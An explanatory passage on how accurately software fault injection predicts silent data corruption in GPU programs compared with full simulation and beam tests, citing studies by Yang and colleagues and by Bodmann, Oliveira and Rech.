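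If the estimates for two designs can each be off by a factor of five in either direction, their ratio can be off by a factor of 25. The errors may largely cancel when the designs are nearly the same, such as two versions of one network on one chip. They are less likely to cancel when one version has a protection that changes the running time or memory use.

The practical problem is probably smaller than the counts of reversed pairs suggest, because ranking two programs in the wrong order does little harm when their failure rates are almost equal. But some reversals are large. LUD, one of Yang's programs, had silent corruption in 74% of the software injections but hardly any in the simulation. A team that relied on the software figure would have prioritized the wrong program for protection.

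Yang and colleagues found 40 pairs in which one program part had both a lower software-level failure rate and lower use of the GPU's resources. In all 40, that part was also less vulnerable in the full simulation. Comparisons are riskier when the two indicators disagree.

Measured fault rates can also improve a software estimate considerably. Bodmann, Oliveira and Rech combined software fault injection, a sensitivity factor from beam tests, and features of the processor and program. For eight programs on two Arm processors, their estimates were on average less than 20% too high or less than 35% too low. These processors are much simpler than a data-centre GPU, so the method may not work as well on GPUs.

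Speed is the strongest argument for software injection. Yang's software experiments took 10 machine-days, while the full simulations took 1,258. An engineer comparing many designs could use software injection to reject the clearly worse ones, then simulate the remaining few in detail or test them in a beam.
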